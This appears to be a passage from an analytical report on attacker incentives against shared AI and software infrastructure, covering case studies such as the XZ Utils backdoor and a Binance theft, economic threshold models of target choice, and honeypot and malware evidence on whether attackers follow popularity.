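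| States preparing disruption | The ability to do damage at a chosen time | $10 million or more for the most capable | Years, much of it spent waiting | Early discovery wastes the work, and later discovery invites retaliation |
| Insiders | Money, revenge or helping an outsider | Small, since they already have access | They can wait for a good opportunity | High, because few people had the same access |

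States preparing to disrupt services are the attackers least interested in the data a system holds. In April 2026 the FBI and other US agencies warned that attackers affiliated with Iran were exploiting programmable logic controllers, small computers that run industrial machinery, across US critical infrastructure. A controller holds little worth selling, but an attacker who takes one over may be able to stop a pump. An AI service that hospitals or utilities depend on could attract the same kind of attacker, even if it stored no secrets.

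North Korea doesn't fit neatly into the table, because it is a state that steals for money. It also benefits from insiders. The US Justice Department has acted against both North Korean hacking and schemes that place North Koreans in remote IT jobs. A government already under heavy sanctions has less to fear from being identified than most criminals do, and it can protect its hackers from arrest.

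### What persistence means

An attacker can be persistent in three ways:

- **Repeated attempts:** the attacker returns to the same target after failing.
- **Long preparation:** the attacker works for weeks or years before taking the step that does the harm.
- **Keeping access:** after getting in, the attacker stays inside or keeps a way to return.

Repeated attempts and preparation can occur separately, though the security industry's term "advanced persistent threat", which usually refers to a state-backed group, tends to combine them. A gang that sends the same fraudulent email to a company every week does almost no preparation, and an employee who copies one file and leaves may have neither prepared nor tried more than once.

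An attacker who wants money has reason to try again if the expected gain from the next attempt is greater than its cost. Money already spent on failed attempts doesn't affect that decision, but what the attacker learned from them can make the next attempt cheaper. An opportunistic attacker who fails can usually find another victim just as good, while one who wants something only a single system holds must either try that system again or give up. Concentrating value in one system therefore encourages repeated attempts.

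Whether attackers try to keep their access depends on their aim. A thief can leave as soon as the money is transferred, but a spy learns more by staying longer, and a saboteur has to keep access until the time comes to use it.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of free programs for compressing files, and most versions of the Linux operating system include it. A volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it for years, largely alone. In 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. The following year, other accounts with little history complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was working too slowly and pressed him to bring in another maintainer. Jia Tan gradually gained the authority to approve changes and publish new versions.

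In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two versions of XZ Utils that contained a backdoor. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins indirectly loads part of XZ Utils. The backdoor would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on those systems without logging in.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March. The compromised versions had reached several test and early-release editions of Linux, but not the stable editions that most servers use. There is no public evidence that anyone used the backdoor.

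The attackers spent more than two years gaining Collin's trust, and the secret key would have given them lasting access that rival hackers couldn't share. Many researchers suspected a state because of this patience. The suspicion is reasonable, but it rests on the assumption that only states are so patient, so the case can't also be evidence for that assumption.

We can learn more from the attackers' choice of target than from their identity. XZ Utils held no money or secrets, so the attackers must have been drawn by its wide use on Linux systems and by the access it gave to the login program, which runs with full administrator privileges. The project was also easier to infiltrate than a company, because they only had to win over one overworked volunteer. Attackers have to be able to see that a target is valuable, but it doesn't have to be famous. Although few members of the public had heard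 of XZ Utils, any programmer could look up which other software relied on it.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reported that the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. The FBI had already blamed the group for the 2025 theft of $1.4 billion from Bybit, another exchange.

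Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, summarised Binance's own account of how the attack developed:

1. In June, an engineer who worked on the systems behind Binance's cryptocurrency wallets clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed a fake version of a common programming tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's passwords and keys, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer and several colleagues did.
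2. In September, someone posing as a project director contacted a second engineer through a genuine job site. After a friendly first interview with a fictitious recruiter, a second interviewer told the engineer to download an "assignment" onto a work computer. It contained malicious code that the computer's security software didn't detect.
3. On 20 October, the attackers used the second engineer's computer to get into one of Binance's internal AI tools, and through it they compromised the computers of the first engineer and a third. On the first engineer's machine they found a token that allowed them to install software on Binance's systems.
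4. On 29 October, they logged on to the third engineer's computer, used the stolen credentials to install their own software and triggered the theft. The transfers took about four minutes.

The attackers persisted in all three ways. They returned after Binance shut them out in June, spent weeks on the false interviews, and had access to the necessary computers for nine days before the theft. After the theft, they had no reason to stay. According to Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, they used a self-destruct mechanism that erased their tools and traces as they left.

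Binance said it had already stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. If TraderTraitor made all of them, and each of these attacks and the successful one cost $1 million, the limit for RAND's level 3, the group would have spent $58 million. Greig reported that investigators and companies had frozen about $3 billion of the stolen money, which leaves $3.3 billion. The group tends to pass stolen funds quickly to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. Even if the launderers paid a tenth of that $3.3 billion, the group would receive $330 million, more than five times its costs. It would therefore have a financial reason to keep attacking despite 57 failures.

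Cryptocurrency also removes much of the difficulty Herley described in turning access into money. No bank can reverse a transfer after the theft, and several of the trading platforms involved argued that they had no power to block one. This makes an exchange an unusually good target, but most AI services hold nothing as easy to spend.

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, thinks Binance's own AI tool was the only new element in the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps, including the fake recruiter, the malicious file and the reuse of stolen credentials, and says that "none of it required a model". He adds that the interview gave the employee a reason to keep quiet, because reporting the file would have meant admitting to a job search on a company laptop. Segal had no information that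 the employee did keep quiet, but a delay in reporting would help any attacker who needs to keep access.

His description of the older steps is hard to dispute. It is less clear how much the AI tool contributed, since the attackers already controlled one engineer's computer and might have reached the others in another way. Binance rebuilt the tool and its access controls afterwards, which suggests the company saw the tool's permissions as part of the problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a similar concern at AI companies, where a coding assistant with broad access may reveal material that its user has no right to see.

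The attackers almost certainly chose Binance for the money it held. Radcliffe notes in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that US authorities have linked TraderTraitor to large thefts meant to raise revenue for the North Korean government. The AI tool was useful because its authority inside the company let the attackers move from one computer to others. That authority didn't extend beyond Binance, so the theft is poor evidence that widely shared AI systems attract such attackers. LiteLLM is a closer test, since it is a gateway that many organisations share and attackers have compromised it twice.

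Even an attack on a shared supplier may have little to do with how many customers the supplier has. The Record's *FBI attributes largest crypto hack of 2024 to North Korea's TraderTraitor* describes how the same group compromised a Japanese maker of cryptocurrency wallet software in March 2024. The group used that access to get into one exchange, DMM, and stole $308 million in May. The supplier was useful as a way into DMM, and it would have worked equally well for that purpose if DMM had been its only customer.

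## When the shared system becomes the best target

A shared AI system is a better target than a smaller one only if the extra gain from attacking it outweighs the extra cost. Nagaraj and Lee calculate how many users the shared system must have for this to happen, treating the number of users as fixed. Economists who study software markets have also modeled what happens when users can switch products, and in some of these models better security leads to more attacks.

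### The threshold

In Nagaraj and Lee's model, an attacker can break into a component that K deployments share or attack a single target that doesn't use it. The choice depends on K and six other quantities, whose values here are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| M | Harm to each deployment if the shared component falls | $1,000 |
| v | Harm to the single target | $5,000 |
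| λ | Weight the attacker places on harm | 1 |
| c_c | Cost of attacking the shared component | $100,000 |
| Π | Expected penalty for being identified after attacking it | $50,000 |
| c_i | Cost of attacking the single target | $5,000 |

The weight λ converts the victims' losses into the attacker's gain. A thief who could keep every dollar victims lost would have a λ of 1. A state that wants to cause disruption may have a much higher λ, because it values the damage itself. The expected penalty is the chance of being identified multiplied by the cost of the consequences to the attacker. For example, if an attacker has a 1% chance of being identified and would pay $5 million to avoid the punishment, the expected penalty is $50,000. Nagaraj and Lee treat the penalty for attacking the single target as negligible.

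Attacking the shared component brings a net gain of λMK − c_c − Π, and attacking the single target brings λv − c_i. The attacker therefore prefers the shared component if:

λMK − c_c − Π > λv − c_i

Moving the costs to the right and dividing by λM gives the threshold K*:

K > K* = (c_c + Π − c_i + λv) / (λM)

With the example values, in thousands of dollars, K* is (100 + 50 − 5 + 5) ÷ 1 = 150. If 100 deployments share the component, the attacker gains $100,000 but pays $150,000 in costs and expected penalties. If 1,000 deployments share it, the net gain is $850,000. Attacking the single target breaks even in both cases.

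| Attacker and defences | K* |
|---|---|
| λ = 1, original costs | 150 |
| λ = 1, shared component twice as costly to attack | 250 |
| λ = 10, original costs | 19.5 |
| λ = 10, shared component twice as costly to attack | 29.5 |

Stronger defences at the shared component therefore deter thieves much more than saboteurs. Doubling the cost of the attack adds 100 deployments to the threshold when λ is 1, but only 10 when λ is 10. As λ grows, the costs matter less and the threshold approaches v ÷ M, which is 5 in this example because the single target is worth as much as five deployments.

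In Nagaraj and Lee's illustration, the threshold is 35.8 deployments for an attacker who wants profit and fears identification, and 4.7 for one who wants disruption and cares little about the consequences. Neither figure is an estimate for real systems.

The formula describes opportunistic attackers, who gain more with every extra victim. A targeted attacker who wants only one of the component's customers gains the same amount whether they attack that customer directly or through the component, so K does not affect the choice. That attacker uses the shared component if c_c + Π is less than the cost of a direct attack. The North Korean hackers who reached the exchange DMM through its wallet supplier may have made this kind of comparison.

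The formula also leaves out the option of attacking nobody. A thief who keeps ten cents of every dollar that victims lose has a λ of 0.1, which gives a threshold of 1,455 deployments. At that threshold, the thief would lose $4,500 by attacking either the shared component or the single target. Attacking the shared component is profitable only if it has more than 1,500 deployments.

The comparison also leaves out the option of spending the same money on several single targets, which Nagaraj and Lee expect profit-seekers to do. Suppose the harm to a single target is $10,000 instead of $5,000, so that each one brings a net gain of $5,000. The formula then gives a threshold of 155 deployments. But the $100,000 needed to attack the shared component would pay for attacks on twenty single targets, with a total net gain of $100,000. The shared component is worth more than that only above 250 deployments.

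### Risk that grows with adoption

An attacker who prefers the shared component also has to decide how much effort to put into it. Nagaraj and Lee represent effort by p, the probability of an attack that hits every deployment. They replace the fixed cost with one that rises with the square of p, so each additional percentage point costs more than the one before:

net gain = λMKp − (κ/2)p²

The number κ sets how steeply the cost rises. The attacker gains by raising p until another percentage point would cost as much as it brings in, which happens at:

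p = λMK / κ

or at 100%, if the formula gives more than that. The best level of effort therefore rises in proportion to the number of deployments.

In their illustration, Nagaraj and Lee set λM at 1 and κ at 2,000, and add harm of 0.15 per deployment from unrelated mishaps. If one unit is $1,000, the results are as follows.

| Deployments | Chance of an attack on all of them | Average harm per deployment in the worst 5% of cases | Expected total harm from the attack |
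|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | $350 | $200 |
| 60 | 3% | $750 | $1,800 |
| 100 | 5% | $1,150 | $5,000 |
| 200 | 10% | $1,150 | $20,000 |

Doubling the number of deployments from 100 to 200 doubles both the chance of an attack and the number of victims, so expected total harm quadruples. The worst-case figure stops rising at 100 deployments only because all of the worst 5% of cases already include a successful attack.

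In the earlier example of firms sharing a flawed model, the chance of a flaw stayed the same however many firms used it. But if an attacker responds to how much there is to gain, each firm that adopts the model makes an attack more likely for all the others. Nagaraj and Lee call such a group "anti-diversifiable", because adding members increases the risk to each one instead of spreading it.

This result depends on κ staying the same as the system grows. If the provider made attacks twice as difficult each time its number of customers doubled, κ would double along with K and the chance of an attack wouldn't change. Total harm would still grow, but only in proportion to the number of customers.

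### Worst-case losses and the incident record

In the first example, a thief with a λ of 1 prefers the shared component only above 150 deployments, while a saboteur with a λ of 10 prefers it at 20 or more. If 100 firms share a gateway, thieves will attack single firms instead, and only saboteurs will prefer the gateway. Since thieves are far more common, most recorded incidents will be thefts from single firms, and the gateway will look safe.

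Nagaraj and Lee make this point more precisely with an example in which 5% of attackers are saboteurs and 80% of the saboteurs' attacks on the shared component succeed. As a result, 4% of all cases are disasters, each causing 10 units of harm. All other losses are smaller and are caused by profit-seekers.

The worst 4% of cases are then all disasters, so their average harm is 10 units regardless of what the profit-seekers do. Across the worst 5%, where about one case in five is an ordinary loss, the average in Nagaraj and Lee's simulation was 8.27 units. Raising the cost of attack may persuade profit-seekers to go elsewhere and so reduce ordinary losses, but it won't change the worst cases if saboteurs ignore the cost.

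Rare disasters are hard to estimate from experience. Suppose someone thinks the yearly chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 1% or zero. If it is 1%, there is still an 82% chance of twenty years without a disaster, so after twenty such years this person should still consider the 1% figure 45% likely. Nagaraj and Lee argue that attackers' incentives add a further problem, because most of the record comes from people who chose not to attack the shared system. More years of it would mainly provide more information about those people.

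The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. If some attackers ignore costs, often succeed and do more harm than anyone else, then they must account for the worst cases. The theorem can't show that such attackers exist. The claim is also difficult to test, because a record without such attacks can't count as evidence against it.

Discovered preparations and failed attempts are a better guide to the worst case than the average loss from past incidents. The XZ Utils backdoor, for example, caused no known losses, but it shows that someone was willing to spend more than two years on compromising a component that many systems share.

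### Changing the assumptions

The threshold is 150 if the attacker's gain rises in proportion to the number of deployments and the costs don't rise. Different assumptions can change the threshold a lot or remove it. The table below keeps the other values from the first example, with λ at 1.

| Assumption | When the attacker prefers the shared component |
|---|---|
| Original | Above 150 deployments |
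| The attack works on only 30% of deployments | Above 500 |
| The gain grows with the square root of K | Above 22,500 |
| The attacker can't gain more than $120,000 in total | Never |
| The attack costs an extra $500 for each deployment | Above 300 |
| The attack costs an extra $1,000 or more for each deployment | Never |
| The penalty rises with the square of K | Between about 184 and 816 |

It is realistic to assume that many thieves' gains grow more slowly than the number of victims. They may have trouble selling ten million stolen records for ten times the price of one million, or laundering ten times as much money. Nagaraj and Lee's general description of profit-seekers allows for this, because the value they can extract levels off as the harm increases. The threshold formula assumes a linear gain instead, so it suits saboteurs better than thieves.

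The assumption about costs matters even more. Suppose the cost of attacking the shared component is c_c + hK, where h is the extra cost for each deployment. The attacker now prefers the shared component if:

(λM − h)K > c_c + Π − c_i + λv

If the single target is worth attacking, λv is at least c_i, so the right-hand side is positive. If h is at least λM, the left-hand side is zero or negative for every K, so the attacker never prefers the shared component, however many deployments rely on it. If h is smaller than λM, the threshold still exists but rises to (c_c + Π − c_i + λv) / (λM − h).

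Such an increase in cost is plausible for a large provider, which can spend some of the revenue from each new customer on security. How large the increase must be depends on the attacker. An extra $1,000 per deployment keeps the thief with a λ of 1 away permanently, but it raises the threshold for the saboteur with a λ of 10 only from 19.5 to about 21.7. Keeping that saboteur away would take an extra $10,000 per deployment.

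Many shared components bring in no money from their users. The volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, for example, gained no resources when another Linux system included it. The value of h may then be close to zero, as the original formula assumes. A free library or gateway can therefore pass the threshold at a size where a well-funded commercial service would still be a poor target.

The penalty can also grow with the size of the system, because police and intelligence agencies put more effort into finding whoever attacks something important. Nagaraj and Lee include a growing penalty in their general model but hold it fixed in their threshold formula. In the last row of the table, the penalty is $50,000 plus $1 times K squared. An attack on 500 deployments then has an expected penalty of $300,000 and a net gain of $100,000. An attack on 1,000 has an expected penalty of $1.05 million, more than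 the thief could gain. Thieves would then concentrate on medium-sized shared systems, leaving the largest to attackers with little fear of being identified.

Falling attack costs could lower or raise the threshold. If AI tools cut both attack costs by 80%, the threshold would drop from 150 to 74, and the penalty would become the main deterrent. If they cut only the cost of attacking the single target, from $5,000 to $1,000, the threshold would rise slightly to 154.

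Nagaraj and Lee call their paper preliminary. Their simulations closely match most of the formulas, but this tests the mathematics and not how real attackers behave. They consider the attacker's aims, costs and AI capabilities the most important unknowns in this part of their work.

### When users can choose a less popular product

So far the number of deployments has been fixed, but customers who worry about attacks can leave. Galbreth and Shor, in *The Impact of Malicious Agents on the Enterprise Software Industry*, a 2010 paper, modelled two competing software firms whose products become more likely targets as they gain users. A buyer compares each product's quality, price and fit with the buyer's needs, and subtracts the expected loss from attacks:

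expected loss = chance of a successful attack × loss if it happens

A firm's chance of suffering a successful attack depends on how many other buyers choose the same product. Suppose such an attack would cost the firm $100,000, and the yearly chance is 5% with the popular product and 1% with a small rival. To be the better choice, the popular product has to be worth at least $4,000 a year more to the firm in other ways.

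One company abandoned a popular product even though it came with better support and more add-ons. The company's chief technology officer explained to one of the researchers that "everything we get, an army of hackers and script-kiddies gets, too". Script-kiddies are unskilled attackers who use other people's tools. In the model, an inferior product can survive because it has too few users to interest attackers.

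Attacks can even increase the software firms' profits. When buyers are reluctant to choose a product that many others use, a price cut wins fewer new customers, so the firms have less reason to undercut each other. Galbreth and Shor found that firms in fierce competition have less incentive to invest in security than monopolists or firms serving a niche. However, they assume that attackers target popular products, so their model can't be evidence that attackers do.

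### How better security can bring more attacks

*Malware and market share* (Arce, 2018) models users and attackers who each choose between two platforms, such as operating systems. Users benefit from sharing a platform with many others. Attackers also benefit from a large platform, because malware can spread further on it. Each platform has a fixed vulnerability, the probability that an attack on it succeeds.

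An earlier conference version, *Malware and Market Share* (Arce, 2016), sets out the calculation. If platform 1 has a market share of s, an attacker's expected gain from targeting it is s² × its vulnerability. Market share counts twice because it determines both the size of the prize and the proportion of users there to be attacked. The expected gain from targeting platform 2 is (1 − s)² × its vulnerability. Attackers will divide themselves between the platforms only if the two gains are equal, which requires:

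s / (1 − s) = √(vulnerability of platform 2 ÷ vulnerability of platform 1)

A platform's market share divided by its rival's is therefore the square root of how many times as vulnerable the rival is. If attacks succeed half the time on both platforms, each has half the users and half the attackers. If platform 1 improves so that only 40% of attacks on it succeed, its market share rises to about 53%, but the proportion of attackers targeting it rises from 50% to 75%. Of every 100 attacks across both platforms, 30 now succeed against platform 1, up from 25.

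This result follows from the model's equilibrium, in which both platforms keep some users, so neither can be clearly better than the other. When platform 1 becomes more secure and more popular, it would attract everyone unless something made it less appealing, and in the model only more attacks can do that. Arce chose this equilibrium because real markets often have two platforms. But real users also stay with a platform for its price, its applications or out of habit, so two platforms can coexist without more attacks on the more popular one.

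The square-root formula also applies to fewer markets than it seems to. With the payoffs in the conference version, both platforms keep some attackers only if neither is twice as vulnerable as the other. The leading platform's share then can't exceed about 59%. Arce's examples include Windows, which had about 91% of the personal computer market at the time, so the model can't explain its dominance.

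Arce (2026), in *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities*, lets the operators of two competing services choose their level of security as well. Each decides how intensively to monitor for attacks, which the model represents as a probability p. An attacker gains v, the value at stake, if the service isn't monitoring, loses v if it is, and pays a cost k in either case:

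attacker's expected profit = v × (1 − 2p) − k

If v is 10 and k is 2, the expected profit is 2 when the service monitors 30% of the time and −2 when it monitors half the time.

The paper's abstract states that targeting rises with market share regardless of a service's defences, but the equations don't establish this. In the model, a service that gains users attracts more attackers only if the expected profits from attacking the two services add up to more than zero. If both services have the values above and monitor equally, that requires each to monitor less than 40% of the time. Above 40%, a larger market share would repel attackers.

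Arce acknowledges that the model alone can't settle whether larger services attract more attacks or fewer, and relies on published studies in which larger targets suffered more. Most of those studies measure the size of firms, not the number of people using a product. The opposite result requires attacks on at least one of the services to lose money on average. Even then, the model makes every attacker choose one service or the other, when in reality many would give up.

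If attackers do follow market share, better security lowers the profit they can expect from each user but also attracts more users for them to profit from. Suppose an AI provider improves its security, and attackers' expected profit falls from $10 to $8 per user. If the number of users then grows from 1 million to 1.2 million, the total expected profit falls from $10 million to $9.6 million. If it grows to 1.5 million, the total rises to $12 million. Arce's model doesn't show which effect is larger.

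When either service improves, the other has a reason to match it. More users also give a service a reason to increase its security, but only if a large enough proportion of attackers target it. With a monitoring cost of 2 and a value at stake of 10, the threshold is 10%. Cheaper AI tools encourage both more monitoring and more attacks, and the model again does not determine the net effect.

### Comparing the models

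In all three models, attackers have a reason to prefer systems with more users, at least while attacks remain profitable, but a smaller system can still be the better target. The models differ mainly in who can react to an attack and in what security does.

| Model | Who makes choices | Effect of better security | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagaraj and Lee's threshold | The attacker, after seeing how the system is built | Raises the number of deployments needed to make it the better target | Customers who join or leave because of security |
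| Arce's 2018 model | Users and attackers | Attracts users, and attackers with them | The cost of attacking, penalties and the operators' own decisions |
| Arce's 2026 model | Users, attackers and both operators | Deters attackers directly but may attract them through users | Attackers who want disruption, and penalties for being identified |

Arce's models suit services whose users benefit from one another's presence, such as social networks and document-sharing tools. Users of a chatbot or a gateway benefit less from one another, although a popular AI assistant may attract more developers who build tools for it. Many customers also know little about the security of the gateway or model they use, so improving it may attract few new customers. In those cases, it is reasonable in the short run to assume a fixed number of deployments, as Nagaraj and Lee do.

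The models also assume that the attacker knows how many deployments share the component. An attacker can easily find this out for an open-source library, but the operator of a private gateway may not publish its customer list. None of the models includes an attacker who fails, learns from the attempt and returns, so they can help explain which system attackers choose but not how long they persist.

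A security improvement can make a system the preferred target if it attracts enough new users. Suppose 140 firms use a gateway, and a thief would prefer it to other targets only if more than 150 firms used it. The operator doubles the cost of attacking it, which raises the threshold to 250. If the gateway's improved reputation then attracts another 120 firms, the total reaches 260 and the gateway becomes the thief's preferred target for the first time. But the thief would gain only $10,000 by choosing it over other targets, compared with $110,000 if the gateway had grown to the same size without the improvement.

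## Whether attackers do follow popularity

The models of attackers' choices assume that people attack a system more if it has more users. This is hard to test, because popular systems differ from unpopular ones in other ways. Criminals have written far more malware for Windows than for Macs, but they could also buy ready-made tools for attacking Windows. A fair test would compare systems that are equally easy to attack and differ only in how many people use them.

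### Worms on file-sharing networks

*A Model for Opportunistic Network Exploits* (Collins, Gates and Kataria, 2006) came close to such a test. It counted the worms that spread between January 2003 and December 2005 through five file-sharing networks, which people used to copy files from one another's computers. A worm put copies of itself in a user's shared folder under a tempting name, such as the title of a new film, and spread when other people downloaded them. This trick was about equally easy on every network, so attackers who wanted as many victims as possible should have preferred the largest.

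The researchers took the worms from a database kept by the security company Symantec and separated new worms from variants of existing ones.

| Where the worm could spread | Variants | New worms |
|---|---|---|
| Several networks | 154 | 78 |
| FastTrack alone | 122 | 62 |
| FileTopia alone | 4 | 0 |
| Gnutella alone | 3 | 1 |
| eDonkey alone | 3 | 3 |
| MP2P alone | 0 | 0 |

A network's market share predicted its share of worm variants but did not reliably predict its share of new worms. An extra ten percentage points of market share went with roughly six more percentage points of the variants (coefficient 0.63). Collins and colleagues concluded that opportunistic attackers prefer to modify worms that can reach many users.

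Variants of a worm could increase with market share even if nobody chose a network for its size, because a worm on a popular network reaches more people who know how to alter it. The author of one variant of Blaster, a Windows worm, made it by altering the copy that had infected his own machines.

The contrast between new worms and variants is also weaker than it looks. The coefficient for new worms was 0.39, with a standard error of 0.44, so the true effect could be zero or larger than the effect for variants. The paper marks the coefficient for variants, 0.63, as significant at the 1% level, but with a standard error of 0.29 it is significant only at about the 3% level. When the researchers used the number of users and the number of worms instead of shares, popularity predicted neither new worms nor variants.

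Differences between the networks mattered more. FastTrack, which included the popular program Kazaa, attracted many more worms than expected for its size, and eDonkey attracted fewer. Collins and colleagues suggest this may be because FastTrack was more popular in the United States and eDonkey elsewhere. If so, attackers cared about who the users were as well as how many.

Three years of monthly data can show whether attacks on a network rose and fell with its number of users, but five networks are too few to separate the effect of size from everything else that made FastTrack unusual. More than half of the new worms could also spread on several networks, some by looking for any folder with "share" in its name, so the people who wrote them didn't have to choose between networks.

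### The forecast about Macs

Apple's computers offered another test. O'Donnell (2008), in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, used game theory to predict when criminals would start writing malware for Macs. The model assumes that every other computer runs antivirus software that stops 80% of attacks, that no Mac runs any, and that all computers are worth the same to an attacker. If f is the share of computers that aren't Macs, attacking Macs becomes equally profitable when:

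(1 − 0.8) × f = 1 − f

The solution is f = 5/6, so Macs become worth attacking at a market share of about 16%. Out of every 1,000 computers, about 833 would then be PCs, and antivirus software would leave 167 of them exposed. The remaining 167 computers would be Macs, all unprotected.

In April 2012, malware called Flashback infected about 700,000 Macs, when Apple's market share was only about 11%. According to an article carried by MacSurfer that month, O'Donnell attributed this to antivirus software improving more than he had expected, which made PCs less attractive targets. In a recent test, even the worst product had detected about 93% of malware. Using a detection rate of 93% instead of 80% lowers the threshold for attacking Macs to a market share of 6.5%.

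The explanation is reasonable, but it makes the model hard to disprove. The best product in the same test detected 99.7% of malware, which would put the threshold at 0.3%. Market share is almost as uncertain. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* put Apple's share at roughly 7% worldwide and more than 10% in the United States. A year before Flashback, TUAW's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf* (2011) cited visitor counts from popular websites that put Apple's share between 11.7% and 17.6% in several countries. By that measure, Macs had already passed the original 16% threshold in some places.

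The revised model also predicts more attacks on Macs than occurred. With Macs at 11% and antivirus software stopping 93% of attacks, 1,000 computers would include 110 exposed Macs and only 62 exposed PCs, so under the model criminals should have been abandoning Windows. But the security company Kaspersky had counted only about 250 instances of Mac malware by that month. Three years later, with Apple's share still growing, MacDailyNews (2015) quoted the analyst Rich Mogull as saying that all the Mac malware ever seen amounted to less than an hour's worth of Windows malware.

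One reason is that changing targets takes effort, which O'Donnell acknowledged the model leaves out. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that criminals who attacked Windows had tools, markets and shared knowledge that took time to build. Windows' popularity had helped create these resources, which then kept attackers on Windows even when Macs were easier to infect. Similarly, criminals who build tools for attacking one popular AI gateway may keep using them after customers start moving to another.

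Flashback also depended on an unpatched flaw in Java, which was widely installed. Apple released its fix 48 days after Oracle, Java's owner, had released its own. The attack does not show that infecting Macs paid well, since TechRadar's *Macs and malware* reported that the people who controlled Flashback never received any money from it.

### Reusing old exploits

Mass attackers also avoid the work of developing new exploits for software they can already attack. Allodi, Massacci and Williams argue in *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model* that such attackers keep using an old exploit as long as enough people remain vulnerable to it.

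Suppose a program has 10 million users, an attacker earns 10 cents from each infected machine, and a new exploit costs $300,000. If 2 million users have installed the patch for the old flaw, a new exploit would bring back only those 2 million victims, worth $200,000, so the attacker does better to wait until more than 3 million have installed it. If the program had only 2 million users, a second exploit would not be worth developing even if every user had installed the patch.

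Allodi and colleagues tested the idea on attacks that Symantec's products had recorded on more than a million computers, each followed for up to three years. When they compared pairs of attacks on the same computer, the second attack was more likely to exploit a new vulnerability than the same one again only if the two were more than two years apart. Attackers also rarely used two different vulnerabilities in the same version of a program. The main exception was a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7. Nearly the same code worked on both, so the second exploit took almost no extra work.

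The study doesn't compare popular programs with unpopular ones, so it tests only indirectly whether attackers follow popularity. It suggests that mass attackers respond to the number of users who are still vulnerable, which may be far below the total. A library with a million users who rarely update it could interest them more than one with 5 million users who update it every week. The records come from 2013 or earlier and cover attacks on large numbers of ordinary users, so they are weak evidence of how a state would choose a target.

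### Decoy AI servers

Researchers can study attacks on AI systems with honeypots, decoy servers that have no real users and record everyone who contacts them. The security company GreyNoise ran decoys that imitated Ollama, a program for running AI models on your own computer. The decoys recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026.

A session is a single visit to a decoy, so the total doesn't reveal how many attackers there were. Two internet addresses made 80,469 of the visits, or 88%, in eleven days. They tested for more than 73 AI models, mostly with harmless messages such as "hi" or a question about the number of US states. GreyNoise concluded that a professional attacker was looking for badly configured gateways that would give free access to commercial models. Both addresses had previously tried to exploit more than 200 other vulnerabilities. This looks more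 like an established group adding AI to a long list of targets than a new group drawn to AI.

The other main campaign tried to make servers connect to addresses that the visitors controlled, which would reveal whether a server was vulnerable. It used 62 addresses in 27 countries and made 1,688 visits in two days over Christmas. GreyNoise thought the visitors were probably security researchers or people looking for flaws to earn rewards. They used common research tools, but the scale made GreyNoise suspect that some were going beyond normal research.

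*Proof Over Prediction*, a later study by another security company, Zenity, used decoys that imitated AI gateways and agents as well as model servers, and recorded nearly 10,000 attack attempts. A serious flaw in the gateway LiteLLM was disclosed on 10 April 2026, and attackers tried to exploit it within five days. The decoys received nearly 600 such requests over six weeks, from only eight addresses. A separate campaign, using more than 20 addresses, made almost 3,000 attempts to steal the keys that a LiteLLM gateway holds.

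These two campaigns account for more than a third of the attempts, and LiteLLM is one of the most widely used gateways, with close to 100 million downloads a month. This fits the idea that attackers follow popularity, but Zenity chose which products to imitate, and decoys of LiteLLM can't record attacks on obscure gateways. A better test would compare how many separate attackers target equally vulnerable decoys of popular and obscure gateways.

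Some of the intruders had no reason to care about popularity. One group had run out of paid credit with its AI provider and was using a decoy server as a backup for its own team of AI agents. Any unprotected server with a working model would have worked. Both companies also sell protection against such attacks, so they have a reason to emphasise the danger, although the threat looks smaller in their counts of addresses than in their counts of visits.

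Neither study provides much evidence about attacks on OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The visitors mostly found the decoys by scanning the internet for machines left open. An attacker who wanted to break into a major provider would be more likely to trick an employee, steal a password or compromise a supplier, and a decoy server would record none of this. GreyNoise's visitor did want access to popular models, including those of every major developer, but looked for them on other people's badly protected servers.

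### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP, a programming language, runs on an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in. If attackers follow popularity, these flaws should have attracted many of them.

Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported that attempts to exploit PHP2Shell began on 17 October, four days before the fixes. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reported that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and millions by the next day. The article also reported that Japanese banks and airlines had taken services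 offline as a precaution. Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen any attempt succeed.

The number of attackers was again much smaller than the number of attempts. In the first 48 hours, the decoys described in OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) received suspicious requests from only nine addresses, one of which sent 269 of the requests. By 26 October, a larger group of decoys run by the Delft Threat Intelligence Lab had recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses. Of these addresses, 171 had gone beyond testing and were sending malicious code.

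There were still no reports of mass exploitation by that date, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws, but withdrew the claim because it couldn't confirm how the attackers had got in. The clearest successes were on a decoy server run by Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity, where intruders gained control 35 times. Karimi had configured it to make the attack easier, so this showed that the flaws could be exploited, but not that an exploit would work on ordinary websites.

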